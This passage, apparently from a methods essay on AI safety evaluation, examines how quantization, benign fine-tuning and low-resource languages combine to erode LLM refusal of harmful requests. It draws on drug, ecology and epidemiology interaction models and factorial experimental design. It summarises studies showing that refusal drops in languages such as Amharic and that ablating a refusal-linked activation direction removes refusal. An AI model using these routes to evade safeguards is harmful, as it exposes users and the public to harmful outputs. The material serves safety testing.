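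| Shared threshold (probit) | Both changes wear down the same margin, which follows a normal curve | see below | 47.4% |
| Shared threshold (log-odds) | The same, with a logistic curve | see below | 52.8% |
| Multiplied risks | The changes weaken separate safeguards that must both fail | 15 × 25 ÷ 5 | 75% |

If the model with both changes complies with 45% of requests, the losses compound relative to the predictions from the larger single effect, independent routes and added percentage points. But 45% is lower than the two threshold predictions and the prediction from multiplying the risks.

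### When either change is enough

In an example with 1,000 harmful requests, we again assume that each model's replies are fixed, and also that neither change ever restores a refusal. The original model complies with 50 requests and refuses 950. Quantization alone breaks 100 of those refusals, and fine-tuning alone breaks 200. If no refusal needs both changes to break it, the combined compliance rate depends only on how many refusals are in both groups.

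If fine-tuning breaks every refusal that quantization breaks, the model with both changes complies with 250 requests, the same number as with fine-tuning alone. If the two changes break entirely different refusals, it complies with 350, which is what adding the percentage-point increases predicts. If the overlap is left to chance, fine-tuning also breaks about 21 of the 100 refusals that quantization breaks (100 × 200 ÷ 950), and the model complies with 329 requests.

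Pharmacologists call this chance-overlap prediction Bliss independence, after Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, who described poisons that "act independently and diversely". In the example given in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, two compounds may damage different vital systems of an organism. It has to survive both, so the surviving fractions multiply. For a language model, refusal is the equivalent of survival. The original model doesn't refuse everything, so the product needs a correction for the baseline:

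combined refusal rate = refusal with A × refusal with B ÷ baseline refusal

Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025) use the same correction in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*. They stress that only multiplying survival rates, which correspond to refusal rates here, matches the assumption that sensitivities to different stressors are unrelated.

Bliss also allowed for partial overlap. *Drug Combinations* gives his formula, in which *E*₁ is the larger effect, *E*₂ the smaller, and *r* the correlation between susceptibility to one and to the other:

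combined effect = *E*₁ + *E*₂(1 − *E*₁)(1 − *r*)

The predicted combined effect equals the larger single effect when *r* is 1 and the effect expected under independence when *r* is 0. In the example, fine-tuning breaks 21.1% of the original refusals and quantization breaks 10.5%, so setting *r* to 0.5 gives a predicted combined compliance rate of 28.9%.

Adding the points lost to each change assumes that no request is affected by both. Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, object to addition as a default because it assumes that animals sensitive to one stressor are insensitive to the other, and they know of no empirical support for that. The assumption seems no more likely to hold for language models, where a request that barely triggers refusal is probably vulnerable to both changes.

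Still, the additive figure is useful because it is the highest the combined rate can go if every refusal that breaks under both changes together also breaks under at least one of them alone. If the combined rate is 45%, at least 100 of the 1,000 requests must get through only when both changes are present. This inference is weaker if a change also restores some refusals, as quantization did in Kaya's tests, because the change's net effect then understates how many refusals it breaks.

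### When both changes wear down the same margin

Suppose each request has a margin, which is how far the model's tendency to refuse exceeds the level at which it would comply. Suppose also that each change lowers every margin by a fixed amount. Bliss (1935) applied the same idea to poisons. If animals' tolerances are normally distributed, the share that dies rises with the dose along a cumulative normal curve. The probit scale inverts this curve to convert percentages into standard deviations.

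On this scale, 5% is −1.645, 15% is −1.036 and 25% is −0.674. Quantization lowered the margins by 0.61 standard deviations and fine-tuning lowered them by 0.97. Together they lower the margins by 1.58, which leaves the average request 0.07 standard deviations above the threshold and puts 47.4% of requests below it.

The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses because about 224 of the 1,000 requests have a margin wide enough to withstand either change alone but too narrow for both. Neither change becomes stronger in the presence of the other. The log-odds version follows the same logic but assumes a curve with heavier tails, which raises the prediction by 5.4 points.

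Researchers can check this model's prediction before they test the two changes together. If there is only one margin, any refusal that quantization breaks should also break under fine-tuning, the stronger of the two changes. Additivity implies that the two sets of broken refusals don't overlap. Comparing the two single-change models' replies to each request would show which prediction is more accurate.

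Bliss independence also has a weakness when two degradations share a margin. *Analysis of drug combinations* gives a simulated case in which a dose of 4 has a 25% effect and a dose of 8 has a 91% effect. If a researcher treated the dose of 8 as two different drugs at 4 each, Bliss independence would predict an effect of about 44%, and the drug would appear synergistic with itself. Demidenko and Miller (2019), in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, accept this as a theoretical limitation but reply that nobody splits one drug into two doses in practice. The limitation is harder to dismiss for language models, because fine-tuning and quantization may weaken the same thing, in which case they would in effect be two doses of one drug. Graded doses can test whether this is so.

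Ecologists also have a threshold model, described in *Predicting the synergy of multiple stress effects* (Liess, Foit and colleagues, 2016). It assumes that each animal has a general capacity for stress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each stressor is converted into a stress level using the mortality it causes alone. The model adds these levels and predicts that every animal whose capacity is below the total will die. Liess and colleagues built it after comparing 23 pairs of toxicity curves, each pair measured with and without an added environmental stress such as food shortage. The added stress made animals up to 100 times more sensitive to low-effect doses of a toxicant. The model explained 38% of the variation in this change in sensitivity at doses killing half the animals, and 49% at doses killing a tenth, but it was tuned on the same data.

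The animal-stress model predicts a combined compliance rate of about 70% on the 950 requests that the original language model refuses. In the animal-stress model, a stress that kills a tenth of the animals already covers about a quarter of the stress scale, so two modest stresses together move the population into the steep middle of the curve. The probit version predicts 47.4% from the same three rates. The hypothesis that both changes act on a shared threshold is therefore incomplete as a prediction unless it also specifies the shape of the curve and where the original language model lies on it.

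### When two safeguards must both fail

Multiplying the risks makes sense if a harmful request has to get past two safeguards in turn. Suppose 25% of requests get past the model's own refusal and 20% of those get past a separate filter, so 5% get through. A change that triples the first rate to 75% raises the overall rate to 15%, and a change that disables the filter raises it to 25%. Both changes together raise it to 75%. This could describe a deployed product in which one change affects the model and another affects the filter, but it fits two changes to the same model's weights less naturally.

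### Why epidemiologists compare with the sum

Epidemiologists have an established preference for the additive prediction. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) traces this preference to Kenneth Rothman, who defined two causes as biologically independent when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. By 2007, the STROBE reporting guideline for observational studies described a consensus that the additive scale was more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions.

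Their example uses lung cancer deaths among 17,800 asbestos workers and 73,763 other workers. Deaths per 100,000 people were 11.3 with neither asbestos exposure nor smoking, 54.6 with asbestos alone, 121.0 with smoking alone and 601.9 with both. Addition predicts 164.3 for people with both, so the interaction contrast is 437.6 excess deaths (95% confidence interval 213.8 to 661.3). Multiplication predicts 584.7, and a test found no departure from it (P = 0.96). In the asbestos study described earlier, by contrast, the joint risk was consistent with addition and well below what multiplication predicts. The rule that fits best in one population may therefore not fit best in another, even for the same two exposures.

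Many medical studies report only relative risks, so Rothman devised a version of the contrast that needs nothing else, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI):

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

Each RR is a rate divided by the baseline rate, so the RERI equals the contrast divided by the baseline. The RERI is 38.7 for the asbestos workers. For the language model at 45%, it is 9 − 3 − 5 + 1 = 2, so the 10-point excess over addition is twice the 5% baseline. Like other ratios, the RERI is unstable when the baseline is low, so safety researchers who know all four rates are better off reporting the contrast itself.

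Katsoulis and Bamia warn that assuming additivity can give impossible results for factors that lower the risk. If two drugs each cut a risk by 75% and the RERI is zero, their joint relative risk would be −0.5, but a relative risk can't be negative. They solve this by recoding such a factor so that its absence counts as the risk. The same problem arises when a perturbation strengthens refusal.

They also extend the measure to three factors, which matters for a model that has been fine-tuned, quantized and deployed in another language. The total excess is RR₁₁₁ − RR₁₀₀ − RR₀₁₀ − RR₀₀₁ + 2, and it splits into three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction that needs all three factors. Among 15,903 Greek women, they estimated the total for poor diet, obesity and smoking at +1.20. The three-way interaction was +1.98, while each pairwise interaction was negative. The total and the pairwise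 estimates were not statistically significant, but they show how three pairwise tests could each find no super-additive loss even when all three changes together produce one.

Rothman's definition of independence predicts the sum of the two effects, whereas Bliss's predicts less because some victims would have died from either cause. The difference is negligible for rare diseases and only 2.1 points in the worked example. But if two changes each raised compliance from 5% to 45%, addition would predict 85% and Bliss independence 68%. The epidemiologists' consensus is about which scale suits decisions, so it gives little reason to expect independent damage to equal the sum.

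### What happened when ecologists tried several predictions

Researchers who study multiple stressors, such as warming and pollution, have already faced this problem. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* describes one review that found synergy in over half of 150 studies and another that found it in only a third of 112 experiments. The reviews probably differed because they defined synergy differently.

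Dey and Koops compared five predictions. In simulations with 250,000 combinations of conditions, the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions was 44 percentage points of mortality. They then reanalysed 121 real two-stressor experiments. Only 29% of the results were within 5 points of simple addition, but 54% were within the range of the five predictions. Another 24% were above all five and 22% were below. Many results that look like interactions when compared with the sum are therefore consistent with some form of independent action.

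They also looked for a cautious default, a prediction that would always be the highest, but found none. On average, simple addition underestimated mortality by 8.0 points, and the model of Liess and colleagues overestimated it by 5.7 points. Individual errors were far larger, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for every prediction.

Morris, Loewen and colleagues (2022), in *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems*, compared three predictions across 296 experimental responses to warming combined with another stressor. The larger single effect was closest in 52% of cases, and addition and multiplication in 23% each. But 77% of the responses were outside the range of all three predictions, so even the closest was often wrong. The best prediction mostly didn't depend on whether the two stressors worked in similar ways, contrary to what Morris and colleagues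 had expected. That is a discouraging precedent for choosing a prediction based on mechanism, although evidence about what happens inside a language model can be much more direct.

### Where refusal fails in low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%, and seven had shares in between. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language, most of them machine-translated from English. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not.

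| Model | High-resource | Medium | Low-resource | Lowest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 4.4% (Amharic) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 54.9% (Burmese) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 9.8% (Amharic) |
| **Average** | **87.9%** | **78.9%** | **43.9%** | |

These are refusal rates for harmful prompts. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted the reply as a refusal, so the true refusal rate may be even lower.

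To test whether the models detected the harm, the team compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. Using only the high-resource languages, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and a prompt's position along it is its harmfulness score. Harmful prompts usually scored higher than harmless ones, even in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time.

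Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range where the models normally refuse. Removing the direction cut refusal of harmful high-resource prompts almost to zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

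The team then built a classifier to decide when to add the direction, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were prompts it had caught, but the model still didn't refuse after the team added the direction, so a low score can't be the whole explanation for Qwen.

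### Where refusal fails after benign fine-tuning

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues asked a similar question about 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. They used five harmless English datasets, three of general instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Most versions used LoRA, with 1,600 training examples and three random seeds per dataset. For two models, the team also retrained all the weights on the instruction datasets. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench rose by at least 10 points, the team's threshold for weakened refusal.

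| Model | Original compliance | Versions with weakened refusal | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% (9) | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% (9) | none |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
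| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |

The instruction datasets caused nearly all the weakening of refusal. Mathematics problems weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, and medical questions didn't weaken it in any model. Two AI judges agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers, but no humans checked them.

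The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including a Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that follows each request, just before the model starts its answer. In versions with weakened refusal, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. The more compliance had risen, the less of the gap remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). The requests that a model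 complied with had moved furthest.

### How far this supports a shared threshold

In both studies the model still separates harmful from harmless requests, but the harmful ones score lower on an internal measure linked to refusal. If fine-tuning and a language shift lower the same score, a fine-tuned model answering in Swahili will have its score lowered twice, and it will answer some harmful requests that it would refuse under either change alone. This makes a shared-threshold prediction plausible for this pair of changes but doesn't prove it, for several reasons.

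Neither study tested the combination. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, but Aziz and colleagues didn't fine-tune it, and Cao and colleagues tested it only in English. Cao and colleagues also make no causal claim, because a probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it, so the drift could accompany weaker refusal without causing it.

Their data also count against the simplest threshold model, in which every margin falls by the same amount. Under that model, the requests that fail after fine-tuning should be the ones that were closest to the threshold before it. But the original model's scores predicted failures poorly, ranking a failed request and a refused one in the expected order only 45% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some margins fell much more than others. If the shift from fine-tuning varied between requests as much as the original margins do, and independently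 of them, the probit prediction in the worked example would drop from 47.4% to about 40%, and the observed 45% would count as compounding.

Two changes can also lower the same score without their losses being additive. If each change halves the score, the two together leave a quarter of it, but adding the two losses would predict a score of zero.

Neither study covers quantization, the other change in the worked example. Quantization also strengthens refusal in some models, which doesn't look like a consistent shift in one margin. *Silent Alarm* proposes a way to measure how compression changes a model's internal recognition of danger. Until someone takes such measurements on quantized and fine-tuned copies of the same model, the case for a shared threshold is much weaker for pairs of changes that include compression.

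### Name the prediction first

Pimentel and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction before the analysis, fitting whichever statistical model suits the data, and then testing the prediction against the fitted rates. Otherwise, the software can end up determining the prediction. They cite a review of marine studies, which found that about a third used logarithms, and so tested for multiplied effects, but discussed the results as if they had tested for added ones.

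For safety tests, the choice of prediction should depend on the question, as should the choice of scale. Adding percentage points suits a deployment decision, while a shared threshold, with its curve stated, suits the question of whether fine-tuning and a language shift damage the same mechanism. When there is no reason to favour one mechanism, as with quantization, it is more honest to report a range, like Dey and Koops. But a range from 25% to 75% would be consistent with almost any result, so the researcher should first rule out predictions that don't fit the system, such as multiplied risks for a model with no separate filter. The researcher can do all of this before running the combined model, because every prediction in the table needs only the baseline and the two single-change rates.

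## Which combinations of changes must be tested?

Only testing the combination can show which of these predictions is right. In the first invented example, compliance was 5% in the untouched model, 15% after quantization and 20% after fine-tuning. If nobody tests the model with both changes, its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the interaction contrast could be anything from −30 to +70 points. Testing the other three models on more requests doesn't narrow that range.

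*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of text messages for smokers. A month later, about 41% of smokers who received neither of two kinds of extra message reported that they had stopped smoking. Messages meant to build people's capability to stop raised this to 43%, as did messages about their opportunity to stop. Only 31% of those who received both kinds reported stopping, so the contrast is −14 points. Two separate trials would each have found a small benefit and missed this result, because nobody in them would have received both kinds. Ronald Fisher, who developed factorial experiments for farming research, wrote in the 1930s that experiments on single factors throw "no light whatever" on interactions.

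### The full design for three changes

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels. If quantization (Q), fine-tuning (F) and a language shift (L) can each be present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. The harmful compliance rates below are invented.

| Model | English | Other language (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 10% |
| Quantized (Q) | 8% | 14% |
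| Fine-tuned (F) | 15% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned and quantized (QF) | 20% | 40% |

Separately, quantization adds 3 points, fine-tuning 10 and the language shift 5. If these effects simply added, the rate with all three changes would be 23%, but it is 40%. The 17-point difference has four parts.

| Interaction | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| QF | 20 − 8 − 15 + 5 | 2 |
| QL | 14 − 8 − 10 + 5 | 1 |
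| FL | 28 − 15 − 10 + 5 | 8 |
| QFL (three-way) | (40 − 14 − 28 + 10) − (20 − 8 − 15 + 5) | 6 |
| **Total departure** | 40 − 23 | **17** |

The three-way interaction is how much a two-way contrast changes when the third factor changes. Here the two-way contrast for quantization and fine-tuning is 2 points in English and 8 in the other language, so the three-way interaction is 6 points. Starting from either of the other pairs of factors gives the same result.

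A researcher can measure the total departure from additivity with five cells (the baseline, the three single changes and the full combination), but can't tell which interaction it comes from. If most of it comes from the interaction between fine-tuning and language, a developer will see the problem by testing the fine-tuned model in each language before compressing it. If all 17 points were a three-way interaction, only a test of the final model would reveal the problem.

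These are all interactions in percentage points. In log-odds, adding the three separate effects predicts 38.1%, so almost nothing is left to explain.

The sign of a three-way term is easy to misread. Nikkumbh and colleagues measured all eight combinations of language (English or Korean), quantization and fine-tuning. Loading the model in 4 bits raised the share of flagged answers in English by 5.5 points before fine-tuning and 1.1 after it. In Korean the increases were 2.4 and 3.2 points. The interaction between quantization and fine-tuning is −4.4 points in English and +0.8 in Korean, so the three-way term is +5.2. Most of this term comes from the sub-additive result in English, not from unusual damage in Korean. The term has no confidence interval, and the figures before fine-tuning come from a single run.

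### Two codings of the same effects

Regression software needs the factors as numbers, and the choice of numbers changes the output. If 0 means absent and 1 means present, the example becomes:

rate = 5 + 3Q + 10F + 5L + 2QF + 1QL + 8FL + 6QFL

Each coefficient then describes an effect when the factors outside its term are absent. For example, the coefficient of 3 for Q is the effect of quantizing the original model in English. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), a tutorial on contrast coding, warns that an apparent general "main effect" under this coding is the effect at the other factor's baseline.

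The other common coding uses −1 for absent and +1 for present. The main effect of a factor is then its average effect over every setting of the other factors, as the statistician Frank Yates defined it in 1935. Quantization adds 3 points to the original model in English and 4 in the other language. It adds 5 points to the fine-tuned model in English and 12 in the other language, so its main effect is the average of these four numbers, 6 points.

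| Term | Coefficient, 0/1 coding | Yates's effect | Coefficient, −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| F | 10 | 16.5 | 8.25 |
| L | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| QF | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| QL | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FL | 8 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| QFL | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Yates defined a two-way effect as half the average two-way contrast, so QF is 2.5, half the average of 2 and 8. With that convention, every effect in a balanced experiment has the same standard error. His three-way effect is 1.5, a quarter of the 6 points calculated above. The regression coefficients are half of Yates's effects because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units.

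*Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) shows that, with two factors, the 0/1 and −1/+1 codings give the same interaction apart from a scaling factor, but different main effects. With three factors, only the three-way term matches in this way. The 0/1 coefficient for QF measures the interaction in English alone, while the −1/+1 coefficient averages it over both languages. A reported "interaction of 1.5" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper gives its formula.

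Statisticians argued about which effects matter as soon as Yates had defined them. Walwyn and colleagues recount that Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935 that experimenters want the effect of a treatment in a particular setting, which an average can hide when there are interactions. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two were the same, and that only factorial experiments can reveal interactions. Neyman's point is strong for a developer, who deploys a particular model rather than an average of four. The 6-point main effect of quantization is half the 12 points it adds to the fine-tuned model in the other language. The 0/1 coefficients, or the eight rates themselves, are easier to use when deciding which model to deploy.

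Some medical guidance advises against factorial trials when an interaction is likely, but this advice doesn't apply when the purpose is to test for that interaction. Walwyn and colleagues explain that the advice suits trials that use the design to answer two separate questions with the same patients.

### A total departure mistaken for a three-way interaction

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran a full factorial study of five OpenAI models, though on programming rather than safety. They varied the output format (none, JSON or XML), the role given to the model (none, a generic developer or an expert) and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme), for a total of 27 prompt conditions. Each model answered 164 programming problems in every condition, and the study measured the share of solutions that passed all the tests.

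For each of the eight combinations with all three constraints, they subtracted an additive prediction from the actual pass rate. The result is the total departure from additivity, equivalent to the 17 points in the example above rather than the 6, although they called it a three-way interaction. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight values were negative, averaging −7.6 points. The largest departure was −12.2 points, for JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency.

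The published tables contain enough information to work out the average two-way and three-way terms for this model.

| Term, GPT-4o-mini | Average (points) |
|---|---|
| Format × urgency | −10.0 |
| Format × role | +1.3 |
| Role × urgency | +1.0 |
| Three-way | about 0 |
| **Total departure** | **−7.6** |

On average, then, there is no three-way interaction. Nearly all the shortfall comes from format and urgency, which a two-factor experiment could have found.

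The shortfall also mostly reflects benefits that didn't add, so calling it damage is misleading. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt, 79.3% when the only change was asking for JSON, and 82.3% when the only change was moderate urgency. The combination with the −12.2-point residual solved 73.2%, one problem fewer than the plain prompt. The additive prediction was 85.4% because two of the constraints had helped on their own. Their benefits may not have added because a format instruction and an urgent tone fix some of the same failures.

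Jadhav and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions by counting the problems solved in one but not the other. They found, for example, that the JSON, expert and moderate-urgency prompt did worse than extreme urgency alone (73.2% against 82.9%, p = 0.004). But two conditions can differ even when all effects are additive, so this test can't establish whether the interaction is real. To test that, researchers have to calculate the interaction contrast for each problem and then resample the problems to get a confidence interval.

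The agreement of all eight combinations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight results share any error in the baseline and so can't independently confirm one another. The formula for the total departure includes the baseline twice, so if the plain prompt happened to score 3 points too low, all eight values would be 6 points too negative.

Other recent studies do report intervals for the interaction. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of a prompt separately. After correction for multiple testing, it found an interaction in one of eight tests, where the contrast in DeepSeek's refusal rate was +4.7 points (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9). Translating a second part into Spanish had lowered refusal by less than translating the first. *SameFact* (2026) varied the framing and the available choices in a two-by-two design and measured how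 sensitive a model's first action was. The interaction was 12.1 points for Qwen (7.4 to 16.8) and 28.0 for Mistral (22.8 to 33.4). Its published rates imply −24.1 for DeepSeek, so an interaction measured in one model may have the opposite sign in another.

### Testing only some of the combinations

Each extra on-off factor doubles the number of combinations. A fractional design tests only a balanced selection of them, which takes fewer runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing.

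Suppose a researcher can test only four of the eight cells in the invented example and chooses the three single changes and the full combination. The selection is balanced because each change is present in two of the four cells. The average rate is (8 + 40) ÷ 2 = 24% with quantization and (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5% without it. The estimated main effect of quantization is therefore 11.5 points, but the true main effect is 6 points.

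The other 5.5 points are the interaction between fine-tuning and the language shift, in Yates's units. In these four cells, fine-tuning and the language shift are both present or both absent when quantization is present, and exactly one of them is present when quantization is absent. The comparison that measures quantization therefore also measures their interaction. In the other four cells, the same comparison gives 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 points, which would make quantization look nearly harmless, so neither half is useful to someone who suspects an interaction.

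Aliasing is less of a problem when there are more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five published improvements to small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, training each combination twice with different random seeds. The improvements were an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers (H). The models had about 51.5 million active parameters and were trained on about 300 million tokens.

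Sengupta coded each switch as −1 or +1 and kept the combinations in which the five numbers multiply to +1, a rule written I = GMSEH. Each effect is then aliased with the effect of the remaining letters, so G is mixed with MSEH, and GM with SEH. The rule contains five letters, so the design has resolution V. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that such designs keep single and two-way effects separate. They don't separate two-way effects from three-way ones.

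The outcome was the models' average error in predicting the next token, so negative numbers are improvements. Based on repeated runs, averages within 0.0043 of zero may be noise.

| Effect | Aliased with | Average |
|---|---|---|
| E (experts) | GMSH | −0.0983 |
| M (Muon) | GSEH | −0.0506 |
| H (hybrid) | GMSE | −0.0365 |
| S (normalisation) | GMEH | −0.0194 |
| G (gate) | MSEH | +0.0018 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 |
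| GM | SEH | +0.0116 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 |

The other four two-way effects were within the noise margin. The large gains were mostly additive, and the model with all five switches on had the lowest error of the 16. But if the three-way effects are negligible, Muon lowered the error by 0.063 without the hybrid and by only 0.038 with it.

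The gate shows what single-change tests miss. Adding it alone to the baseline model lowered the error by 0.019, about as much as normalisation did on average. But it made no detectable difference when averaged over the 16 combinations. This doesn't prove that the gate is useless in the full model, because none of the 16 had the other four switches on and the gate off.

Repeating the runs also mattered, because one run per combination gives only as many results as there are effects to estimate, leaving none to measure noise. A standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are close to zero, gave a variation between runs of about 0.020, but the repeated runs showed it was 0.0036. Normalisation and several interactions that had looked like noise were therefore detectable.

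Sengupta's design would suit a safety team that has five or more candidate changes and wants to know which ones to study further. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used the same kind of 16-run design only to screen main effects and left interactions to a follow-up experiment. A team studying quantization, fine-tuning and language also needs to measure the three-way interaction, so it has little reason to choose a design that can't isolate it.

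A fractional design can also lose its balance if some planned runs are not completed. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations and ran 167, partly because of rate limits on model queries. It reports a check showing that no three-way interaction correlated above 0.30 with any two-way interaction. Anyone whose plan changes midway should run the same kind of check on the runs they completed.

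### One training run, many replies

Fine-tuning requires a training run and quantization requires a new copy of the model, but testing another language just requires more replies from the same model. The 400 combinations in the earlier example (eight levels of compression, five fine-tuned versions and ten languages) therefore need only four training runs and 35 compressed copies.

Statisticians call this a split-plot structure, after farm experiments in which one treatment covers a whole plot and another varies within it. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) describes assigning treatments in two steps, first to whole plots and then to sub-plots. *A framework for classifying and visualising experimental designs when subjects are measured* (2026) stresses that there are therefore two kinds of experimental unit. In this case, the whole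 plots are models and the sub-plots are requests. Running a 440-request benchmark on one fine-tuned model gives 440 observations of that model but only one observation of the effect of fine-tuning.

The result of a single fine-tuning run may be unrepresentative. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao and colleagues found that three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 pairs of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the team's threshold for weakened refusal and others didn't. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, one recipe for a small Llama model gave a compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with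 another. Results also varied when they tested the same model five times with randomly sampled replies. Such repeated tests measure only the variation from sampling, so measuring the variation from fine-tuning requires retraining the model with different seeds.

Fortunately, much of this variation cancels out of an interaction if the researcher pairs the cells correctly. Suppose quantization adds 3 points to the original model, and three fine-tuning runs give these invented results:

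| Seed | Fine-tuned | Same model, quantized | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | +2 |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | +1 |
| 3 | 20% | 27% | +4 |

The fine-tuned models differ by 10 points, but the contrasts differ by only 3, because each quantized copy has the same starting point as the model it was made from. If the researcher had compared a fine-tuned model from one run with a quantized copy from another, the contrast could have been anywhere from −9 to +14. The same logic applies to language. *Teaching Split Plot Experiments With a Boomerang Tin* (2019) notes that analysts judge an interaction between a whole-plot factor and a sub-plot factor against the variation within plots, which is usually smaller than the variation between plots. But if seeds affect some languages more than others, the interaction will vary between runs, so it is safest to calculate one contrast per seed and report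 their spread.

All three contrasts in the table use the same 3-point effect in the original model, so running more seeds won't average out an error in that effect. A researcher can at least test the effect on more requests and, for methods such as AWQ that rely on sample text, make several copies, each using different text. An interval based only on resampling requests also leaves out the variation between seeds. Nikkumbh and colleagues kept all language versions of each request together when they resampled, which suits comparisons between languages, and they state that their intervals don't cover variation between seeds.

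### The order of fine-tuning and quantizing

The label QF does not specify the order of the two steps. The usual route is to fine-tune at full precision, merge the adapter into the model and then quantize everything. Nikkumbh and colleagues did not test this route. They attached an adapter trained at full precision to a 4-bit copy of the original model. Fraser and colleagues trained their adapters on models already loaded in 4 bits, where an adapter can learn to compensate for the rounding errors. On the usual route, the rounding comes after all the training. These procedures produce different models, which may not refuse equally often.

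Evidence that order matters comes mostly from tests of quality. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) applied pruning (removing weights), distillation (training on another model's outputs) and quantization to Qwen2.5-7B in all six orders. The resulting models were equally small, but their quality varied widely. Quantizing early reduced quality because the later training steps required converting the weights back. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found across several Llama models that the stronger compression step should come later. In *QATFactory* (2026), average accuracy on five reasoning tests was 2.7 points higher when quantizing during reinforcement learning than when quantizing afterwards.

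The quantization route that better preserves a model's quality may be worse for its safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, training with quantization tended to weaken safety, while the results for quantizing after training were mixed. A safety test should therefore follow the route the developer plans to use. If the developer is considering two routes, each needs its own QF cells.

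### Controls in every cell

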